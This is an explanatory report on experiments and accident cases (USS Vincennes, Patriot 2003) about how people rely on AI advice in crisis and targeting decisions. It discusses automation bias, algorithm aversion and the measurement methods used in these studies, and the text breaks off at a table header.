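# AI Advice in Crisis Decision-Making: Experimental Evidence on Deference, Escalation and Deterrence

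## Crisis decisions, AI advisers and how they are studied

In international relations, a crisis is a confrontation between states with high stakes, little time and a real chance of war. Leaders and officers must choose between escalation, a step that raises the intensity or scope of the conflict, and restraint, which means declining to take such a step. They have always relied on intelligence analysts, diplomats and military staffs to help them choose. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of that work, and researchers have begun to study the effects by putting people in a simulated crisis and giving some of them analysis or advice from an AI system. The experiments record whether people follow the AI and whether it makes them more willing to use force. Most of this software is for decision support, which means it analyses data or recommends an action while a human makes the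 decision.

Unlike someone planning a budget, a decision-maker in a crisis has little time to check advice, and a wrong choice is hard to reverse. Waiting is also risky, because if the threat is real, delay may lead to the loss of a ship or a city. The decision-maker therefore has a strong reason to want fast analysis from a machine, but is unlikely to find out whether the analysis is any good.

### Where AI enters

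Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways existing AI could affect a state's decision to go to war. A machine could act by itself, for instance by responding to a cyber attack, or a decision-support system could give predictions and recommendations to people who make the final decision.

When people make the final decision, AI can advise them at several stages. One is warning of attacks. Erskine and Miller cite reports that a consultancy, Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems designed to predict an adversary's attacks. Another is intelligence analysis, where software sorts through more imagery and intercepted messages than analysts could review. AI can also help generate courses of action, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists among the tasks that military systems can now assist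 with. In targeting, a system picks out an object, suggests what it is and may suggest a weapon to use against it.

There is much better evidence that AI is used in targeting than in the decision to start a war. Erskine and Miller predict that its direct use in that decision is "imminent and inevitable", but they document only an indirect contribution today, through intelligence.

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) found reasons to doubt the common assumption that AI will speed up such decisions. They took a group of technology and regional experts through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained their likely consequences. The experts first wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. Then they wanted to compare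 its advice with the opinions of the human specialists in the room. Considering the assistant's advice alongside those opinions takes additional time.

The opposite danger also came up in the same discussion. One participant compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that even experienced officials would hesitate to contradict it, especially when time is short. They add that the advice may reflect the assumptions of the agency that builds the system, and that in Washington the Department of Defense has the most money to build one. These points come from a conversation with no comparison group, so they are hypotheses, with no estimate of how large any effect is.

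### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a radar operator misses an incoming aircraft that the system did not flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when an operator fires because the screen showed an attack that was not happening.

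Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is worth following. Kahn and colleagues note that people may do this even when shown evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternative. Calibrated reliance lies between aversion and over-reliance, and means following advice to the degree that its accuracy justifies. How often someone agrees with a machine is not enough to tell these apart, because an officer who accepts nine recommendations in ten may be credulous or sensible, depending on how often the machine is right.

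Automation bias and aversion are not simply two ends of one scale. Kahn and colleagues point out that someone who over-trusts a system cannot also be averse to it, but someone free of automation bias is not necessarily averse. Policymakers have worried mostly about over-trust. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think aversion can do equal harm, and they use a ship as their example.

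### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) includes an endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Humans made that judgement. Aegis did track the flight path correctly. The ship's data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor, at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit.

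Investigators could reconstruct how the crew came to believe otherwise. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. An operator picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft still on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on his display, but the equipment needed manual adjustment to follow a moving track, so it was still receiving signals from the range of the airfield. The crew kept the label "F-14". In the last minute, another operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

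His own console would have shown the reverse. The console of the officer who advised the captain on air threats would have shown the same, but that officer passed the reports on without looking and later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which an operator unconsciously distorts data to fit a story he already believes. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats.

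This fits algorithm aversion only loosely. The key people did not consult the computer's altitude reading, and nobody read it and decided it was wrong. Poor design played a part, because the large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude in real time. The crew also trusted one electronic reading, the transponder code, which they attributed to the wrong aircraft.

The officers quoted in the file disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe doubted that it was decisive. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's information. The safest reading is that the crew had already made up its mind and did not use the correct output available to it.

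### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the crews accepted both classifications.

The Tornado case shows how such a mistake develops. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and by the absence of a reply to its "friend or foe" query. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The aircraft did not reply to the query because its transponder had a fault that the aircrew did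 not know about. The battery was also working nearly alone, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew had about one minute. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, explicitly calls this automation bias. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the 2003 Iraq campaign. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent that the army considered unacceptable. But Hawley warns against putting too much of the blame on the operators. Tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but crews practised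 fixed drills that did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question, and the operators in 2003 acted roughly as that culture had taught them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly to one enemy. With so many friendly aircraft in the radar's view, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually, and the board recommended giving operators more control.

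The Patriot shootings are clear errors of commission, since the crews acted on false output, but they are less clear as evidence about individual psychology. The crew that fired on the Tornado followed its rules of engagement and had almost nothing to check the system's output against. A better-calibrated operator with the same information and the same minute to decide might well have fired too.

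### Systems in use now

Kahn and colleagues report that most AI-based military decision-support systems are still in development, though armed forces already use some. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. According to early press accounts, Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts are probably wrong and attribute the outcomes to the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept.

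The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a system that combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on troop positions, turns an observed threat into a targeting task, and presents a commander with options. A language model lets users question it in ordinary English. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war with Iran, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

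The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The most widely repeated figure is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, credits AI with part of that pace. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives more than 1,000 targets for the first day and 13,000 by the end of the first month, and names Maven as the system that helped.

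Officials have confirmed less. A Central Command spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that the AI technology in use "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", a remark also quoted in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. This confirms that American forces used AI tools, but not how well the tools worked, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Newsmax presents Maven's central role in the pace of the strikes as an assumption.

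A count of targets struck would not measure how much officers rely on AI recommendations, because that requires knowing how many they saw, how many they rejected, and how many of each were correct. The count also covers only the conduct of a war already under way. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that these systems exist to produce as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether faster strikes bring strategic success. The decision whether to strike at all is even further from their purpose, and the evidence on that decision comes mostly from experiments.

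### The experiments

In a survey experiment, respondents read a scenario and say what they would do. The researcher randomly varies one or a few details between respondents. For example, some read that the advice comes from an algorithm, and others that it comes from a human analyst. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is an effect of the detail that changed.

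Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment of this type in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Recording an answer before and after the advice lets the researcher see whether the person changed it.

Randomisation rules out other explanations only for differences that the researcher assigns at random. Kahn and colleagues also compare the West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, and those groups were not randomly assigned. A gap between them could come from military training or from the sort of person who applies, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two. Sample size is another limit. If 236 people are split evenly between two versions and about half of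 each group change their answer, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 13 percentage points either way. A study of that size can detect large effects but will miss many small ones.

A conjoint experiment varies many features of an option at once. Suppose respondents choose between two plans for a strike, each with a randomly drawn source (an AI system or a staff officer), chance of success and expected number of civilian deaths. After many choices, the researcher can compare how often people picked plans from each source, averaging over the other features. If they chose AI plans 46 percent of the time and staff plans 54 percent, the AI label lowers a plan's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points. Methodologists call this difference the average marginal component effect.

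This design lets researchers compare the effect of the label with that of things that ought to matter more, such as casualties. However, the result is an average over combinations that the researcher invented, some of them implausible, and it may hide opposite reactions among respondents. The design also measures preference for one kind of plan rather than reliance on advice, since respondents never hold a view of their own that the advice could shift.

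In a wargame, players take roles in a simulated conflict, usually in teams, and make decisions in one or more moves. Rules or umpires determine the consequences, which carry over into later moves if the game has several. The researcher records the players' actions and often the discussion that led to them, which a survey cannot provide. Organisers can randomly assign teams to play with or without an AI adviser, though many games use no randomisation and are run only a few times.

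Members of a wargame team influence one another, so 200 players in teams of five yield only 40 independent observations. Forceful personalities and the umpire's judgement add noise. Wargames are therefore better at showing how a group argues about an AI recommendation than at measuring how much the recommendation changes the group's decision.

### Do the results carry over?

These experiments may not show how officials would behave in a real crisis. The stakes are hypothetical, the respondents are students or members of the public, and they answer individually, whereas real crises involve groups of officials. In the West Point study, for example, the survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets who completed it earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total.

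Concerns about who takes part in these experiments have a fairly good reply. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared parallel experiments on political elites and the mass public, and concluded in 2022 that his colleagues overstate how differently the two groups decide. He and Jonathan Renshon also reviewed the growing use of surveys and experiments conducted directly on elites.

The comparison is much more informative about effects than about levels. If changing the adviser from a human to an AI moves the public by ten points, a similar change among officials becomes more believable, but the share of a public sample that would order a strike, say 40 percent, does not predict what a cabinet would do. Public results may also carry over to officials less well for AI advice than for most subjects, because reliance on a tool plausibly depends on training and experience with it, and officers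 have more of both. That is why Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets, who will become officers and whose courses already cover working with AI, although they have not yet commanded in a crisis.

Wargames partly address the complaint that experiments study isolated individuals. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in 2022 that political scientists should use wargames for research, in part because they resemble real decision-making conditions more closely than questionnaires do. They treat recruitment, bias and generalisability as problems that researchers must address when designing a game. Even a well-designed game, however, does not expose players to the dangers of a real crisis.

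Experiments cannot reproduce the fear of dying or of killing by mistake, but accident investigations can examine decisions made under it. The Vincennes inquiry could compare a second-by-second record of what the machine displayed with what frightened people believed it displayed, which laboratory studies can rarely do. But because governments investigate disasters, these inquiries do not show how often crews handle the same equipment well. They also provide no simple rule for adjusting experimental results to account for real danger, which does not always make people check a machine more carefully. On the Vincennes, a crew under pressure stopped looking at correct data, and in Kuwait another crew fired on a false classification with a minute to think.

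## Measuring reliance on advice, and how much reliance is justified

To judge whether a crew trusted its machine too much or too little, an investigator needs to know how much the machine changed the crew's mind and how much it should have. Accident files seldom show how much it did, because nobody records what an operator believed just before the output appeared. In an experiment, researchers can ask participants what they believe just before showing them the output.

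### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard procedure is the judge-adviser system, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. The judge answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then keeps or revises the first answer. In a crisis version, an officer might estimate the probability that a rival's military exercise is cover for an invasion, read an AI system's estimate, and estimate again. Researchers often reward accurate final answers to give people a reason to use good advice.

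When an officer agrees with the machine's advice, a researcher can tell whether the advice changed the officer's mind only if the officer also gave an answer before seeing it.

When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the officer starts at 30%, the system gives 67%, and the officer settles on 50%. The officer has moved 20 of the 37 points towards the advice, so the weight on advice is 20/37, or 0.54. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, followed the usual practice of resetting their scores to 0 and 1 respectively. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and unstable when the two are very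 close. A mean of 0.5 can also mislead, since it could come from a group that compromises or from one in which half the people ignore the advice and half copy it.

Many military judgements are choices, such as friend or enemy, or fire or hold. Unlike numerical estimates, choices can't shift by a measurable amount, so researchers use the switching rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing advice. This measure is cruder because it misses influence that doesn't change the decision. An officer whose estimate of the chance of attack rises from 10% to 45% has been strongly influenced, but may still answer "no attack" both times.

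### The four outcomes

If the researcher knows the right answer, each response to advice falls into one of four cells. These are the labels that Kahn and colleagues use:

| | Advice is correct | Advice is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **Person rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Only trials in which the advice contradicts the person's first answer belong in this table, because when the two agree, the person doesn't have to choose between them.

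Including trials where the advice matches the person's initial judgment can badly distort measures of reliance. Suppose two officers each identify 100 aircraft as friend or enemy, helped by a system that is right about 90 of them. Each officer switches to the system's answer half the time when it differs from their own. Without help, one officer is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. If their errors are unrelated to the system's, it will contradict the better officer about 26 times and the weaker one about 50 times, so they will switch about 13 and 25 times. Measured over all 100 aircraft, the weaker officer looks nearly twice as reliant on the system, although both are equally likely to switch when it contradicts them.

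The effect on measured aversion is worse. The better officer already agrees with 72 of the 90 correct recommendations. The other 18 contradict him, and he rejects nine of them, a rejection rate of 50%. A researcher who counted every unchanged answer as a rejection would get 81 out of 90, or 90%. The aversion rates in the West Point study may have this flaw, because the number of trials used to calculate them is roughly the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which would include those where the participant already agreed with the AI.

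The labels also describe outcomes rather than states of mind. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who rejects correct advice may just be confident in their first answer, not particularly distrustful of algorithms. Following wrong advice doesn't always show bias either. If someone has no better way of deciding, their best policy is to always follow a system that is usually right, even though this will sometimes lead to error.

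### Why the comparison needs a human adviser

People discount advice from almost anyone. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their judgments 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Age, gender and how individualistic the country was made no detectable difference.

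Psychologists call this habit egocentric discounting. One proposed explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the reasons behind someone else's. An officer who gives an AI system's advice a weight of 0.37 may look suspicious of machines, but might give a colleague's advice the same weight. To find out whether a low weight is a reaction to AI, a researcher has to give the same advice to a second group and say it came from a human.

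Experiments that compare reliance on human and computer advice must keep the advice itself the same. Logg and colleagues point out that a patient who follows a doctor over a computer may be responding to the doctor's expertise, so in most of their experiments they gave everyone identical numbers and changed only the stated source.

They also showed that self-confidence can easily be mistaken for aversion to algorithms. In one experiment, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's and their own. The two groups had similar opinions of the algorithm, but people thought better of their own judgement than of a stranger's.

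Judging how much reliance would have been right requires a separate benchmark, because a human control does not show this. For numerical estimates with independent errors and no systematic bias, the weight on advice that minimises expected squared error is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and adviser's error variances. If the two are equally accurate, the weight should be 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the judge's, and the weight should be 0.8.

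In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human adviser as one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm as drawing on the estimates of 314 participants. The human's advice warranted a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's almost 1, but people gave them weights of only 0.24 and 0.34 respectively. They relied more on the algorithm than on the human, but the shortfall from the warranted weight was larger for the algorithm.

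### What an alarm justifies believing

The benchmark for a warning system is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Averaging does not work because the system gives no numerical estimate, only an alarm or silence. Bayes' rule requires three numbers: the prior *p*, the probability of an attack before the alarm; the hit rate *h*, how often the system gives an alarm when there is an attack; and the false-alarm rate *f*, how often it gives an alarm when there is no attack.

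An alarm can arise in two ways. There is an attack and the system detects it, which has probability *hp*, or there is no attack and the system errs, which has probability *f*(1 − *p*). The probability that an alarm is real is the first as a share of both:

P(attack | alarm) = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When a system has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of its alarms that are real depends on the prior probability of an attack. If the prior is 1%, 10,000 similar occasions include 100 attacks, which produce 95 alarms, and 9,900 occasions without an attack, which produce 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. If the prior is 20%, the same number of occasions produces 1,900 real alarms and 400 false ones, so 83% are real.

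So "95% accurate" does not mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right. An officer who believes it does will over-rely on the system, much more in quiet times than in periods of high tension. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced a severe version of this problem. Suppose their software had recognised every enemy missile and mistaken only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy target, so about four out of five alarms would still have been false.

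A second alarm helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. With a prior of 1%, two independent alarms from systems this accurate would raise the probability to about 78%. Two alarms that share a faulty sensor provide little more evidence than one. If an AI system reports a probability rather than an alarm, someone has to check whether it already includes a prior, or the user may count the same evidence twice.

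The rule is easier to apply in a laboratory than in a crisis, because an experimenter can tell people the prior and the error rates. Nobody has a reliable frequency for surprise attacks by a nuclear power, and error rates from peacetime tests may not hold against an enemy who is trying to fool the system. Two officials who put the prior probability of attack at 1% and 20% can both apply the rule correctly to the same warning and end up at 16% and 83%. An observer who saw only their reactions might wrongly call one averse to advice and the other credulous.

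### When belief justifies action

Even a correct belief does not settle what to do. Let *B* be the loss that acting avoids if the attack is real, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. With a probability *p* of attack, now counting the alarm, acting brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

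If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If moving bombers away from a threatened base needlessly is one-nineteenth as bad as failing to move them before a real attack, the threshold is 5%. If retaliating against an attack that never happened is nine times worse than failing to retaliate against a real one, the threshold is 90%. The 16% alarm would then justify moving the bombers, but even the 83% alarm would not justify retaliation. These ratios are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. For example, moving bombers could alarm the rival, which would raise *C*.

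An officer who declines to fire after an alarm may therefore trust the system as much as it deserves but have a high threshold for killing people. Experimenters can distinguish this officer from one who distrusts the system if they ask for a probability as well as a decision, but not if they record only the decision.

### Aversion after errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on why people abandon good algorithms. In the first experiment, 361 participants played an admissions officer who had to predict how well business students had done. Some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. Others made the predictions themselves, and a third group saw both their own and the model's results. A control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts for ten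 new students or on their own.

The model's forecasts were better than the participants' own and would have earned an average of $1.78, against $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who saw only the model perform. Participants did not lose significant confidence in themselves after making their own, larger errors.

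The pattern recurred when people predicted how many airline passengers left each American state, a task on which their error was almost twice the model's. It also appeared when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts, so people's preference for their own forecasts cannot fully explain it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human. Among those people, Dietvorst and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in willingness to choose the model in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

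These participants saw a run of imperfect forecasts, so the experiments do not show how people would respond to a single dramatic failure. They suggest that telling operators a system outperforms them may not be enough to keep their trust once they have watched it make mistakes. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

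Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Appreciation, and the experts who ignored everyone

Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm perform and found the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when people were told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. The gap was similar for forecasts of a song's chart position (0.37 against 0.21) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the last result,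 they predicted, on average, that people would prefer the human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants also tended to favour the model or to be roughly indifferent before they saw any results. This suggests, though neither team tested it, that reliance in a crisis depends partly on the user's experience with the system. A radar operator who has sat through years of false alarms resembles the participants who saw the model err, while a head of government who first uses the system during the crisis is closer to Logg's participants.

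Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees and contractors, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017 and whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to either human or algorithmic advice, less than the 0.30 typical of such studies.

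This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. With human advice they forecast about as well as the public, but with algorithmic advice the public did better. The comparison with human advice suggests that these professionals resisted advice in general, although people often use the result to argue that officials will resist AI. The accuracy finding rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them, the cyber sanctions. The professionals volunteered through email lists and differed from the public in many ways besides expertise.

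### What the reviews conclude

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is the broadest attempt to explain when each tendency appears. Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors pooled 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human and that the task does not require attention to an individual's circumstances. If either condition fails, people prefer the human. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, for example.

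If this extends to crises, people would be more willing to accept an AI system's reading of a radar track than its judgement of whether a particular leader is bluffing. That is an extrapolation, and it concerns how capable people think the system is. They could prefer an AI system that sounds capable but isn't. The results of Bailey and colleagues make this risk plausible, since people gave more weight to advisers who merely sounded better.

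Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 effects from 76,142 people. It finds that consumers are slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Experiments from 2015 or 2019 may therefore not apply to officers who now question a language model in ordinary English, since they used statistical models described in a line or two.

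One such artefact may come from whether people have to act on the advice. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it. The preference was also weaker when the decision felt remote from their own lives. If these findings hold outside consumer choices, respondents to an imaginary crisis might accept AI advice more readily than officials in a real one.

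Asking officials which kind of adviser they prefer would not show how much they rely on advice. In two studies of geopolitical forecasting, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* found that people said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences made no difference to how much they changed their answers after receiving advice. The most important factors were how far the advice was from their first answer and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

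## AI advice in identifying friendly and enemy aircraft

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Two linked experiments gave civilians and cadets a much simpler version of that decision. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, and Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment at West Point. Both experiments recorded participants' answers before and after the advice.

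### The task and the nine conditions

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In the five easier rounds, the features were partly obscured, but a careful person could still work out the answer from the guide. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure.

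In eight of the nine conditions, a "team member" gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing", and whether its advice was correct. In the ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

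Half of the eight advice conditions gave wrong advice. If all were equally likely, as the published shares suggest, the adviser was right about half the time, regardless of what participants read about its testing. By the strict definition of calibrated reliance, participants should have ignored the advice, but they had little chance of discovering this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds. The experiments therefore show how people respond to the description of an adviser and how often its advice leads them into error, but not whether people learn how good a real system is.

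### Adviser type and stated testing

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only urban adults. Participants changed 23% of their answers after seeing advice, according to the June 2023 preprint, which has the full results.

That rate understates the influence of the advice, because random advice on a question with two possible answers contradicts only half of all first answers, however skilled the participants are. If participants rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, they changed their answer in a little under half of the disagreements.

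Describing an adviser as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points for AI advice and 1.6 for human advice. Even effects this small are statistically clear with about 80,000 advised decisions. Among extensively tested advisers, people switched most often when the adviser was human, but among those still in testing, they switched more often when it was an AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning, which is a plausible interpretation but one made after the fact.

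The statement about testing also mainly influenced people who already trusted AI. Participants who scored below the median on a trust questionnaire responded similarly to both kinds of algorithm, while those above it were substantially more likely to follow the tested one. Certifying an algorithm as reliable may therefore do little to persuade an officer who distrusts AI in general.

How often people changed their answers after AI advice also varied with their practice scores. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to the algorithm's description, switching about 20% of the time for a tested algorithm and 16% for an untested one. When the advice came from a tested human, people switched about 24% of the time regardless of their practice score.

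The practice score measures ability at the task at least as much as it measures self-confidence, which is how Horowitz and Kahn treat it. Most people apparently couldn't do the task, since the average score was 2.65 out of 5 and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following a well-tested adviser. A trained radar operator is in a different position, so the overall level of switching is weak evidence of how often military crews would switch.

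### Does a little knowledge of AI make people over-rely on it?

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's knowledge of it increases. They theorized that people with no background in AI distrust it, people with limited knowledge trust it too much, and people with extensive knowledge know when to check its advice. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with slight knowledge of a subject tend to overestimate their grasp of it.

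They measured background in AI with an index from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions on AI made up a fifth of the index. Familiarity with AI (how much a person had heard, read or studied about it) and experience with programming and AI applications each made up two-fifths. Holding other characteristics constant, their model predicted that people at the bottom of the index would switch after 20% of AI recommendations. The predicted rate peaked at 25% partway up the index and fell to 16% at the top.

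The rise in switching has better support than the fall. In the model, the log-odds of switching change by 1.289 times the index minus 1.547 times its square, which peaks at an index of 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the fitted curve only rises for most of the sample. The 16% rate also appears to be an extrapolation, because the formula gives it at an index of 1 and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the formula gives roughly 19%, about the same as for people with the least background. These are calculations from the published coefficients.

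For knowledge alone, the high end of the curve depends on very few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants got both quiz questions completely right. Simple averages of reliance also fall, but they peak at an index of about 0.2, half the value in the model. The data therefore support a modest rise in reliance as people gain some background, but leave it uncertain where reliance starts to fall and by how much.

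The data don't fully support the Dunning-Kruger label. Horowitz and Kahn measured what people knew about AI, but not how much they thought they knew, so they can't show that people with middling knowledge overestimated themselves. A little contact with AI may instead make people more willing to take its advice. The curve also counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean more bias.

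Better evidence that AI background improves judgement comes from participants who did badly during practice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases where these participants switched their answers. As AI background increased, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from around 50% to nearly 70%. This comes closer to measuring calibration than the curve does, although it leaves out everyone who should have switched and didn't.

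### The cadets at West Point

To compare the cadets with similar civilians, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people in the nine-country data who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups had an average age of 22, but 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

The switching rates need some care, because Kahn and colleagues give two sets that don't match. Their descriptive tables put average switching at 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, while the rates they discuss in the text are about half as large. For the public, the text gives 12.1% with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, which add up to the 23% in the table. The likely explanation is that they divided the switches in each condition by all the trials with advice, rather than by the trials in that condition. If so, doubling the rates in the text gives approximately the true ones:

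| Adviser | Public, as reported | Public, doubled | Cadets, as reported | Cadets, doubled |
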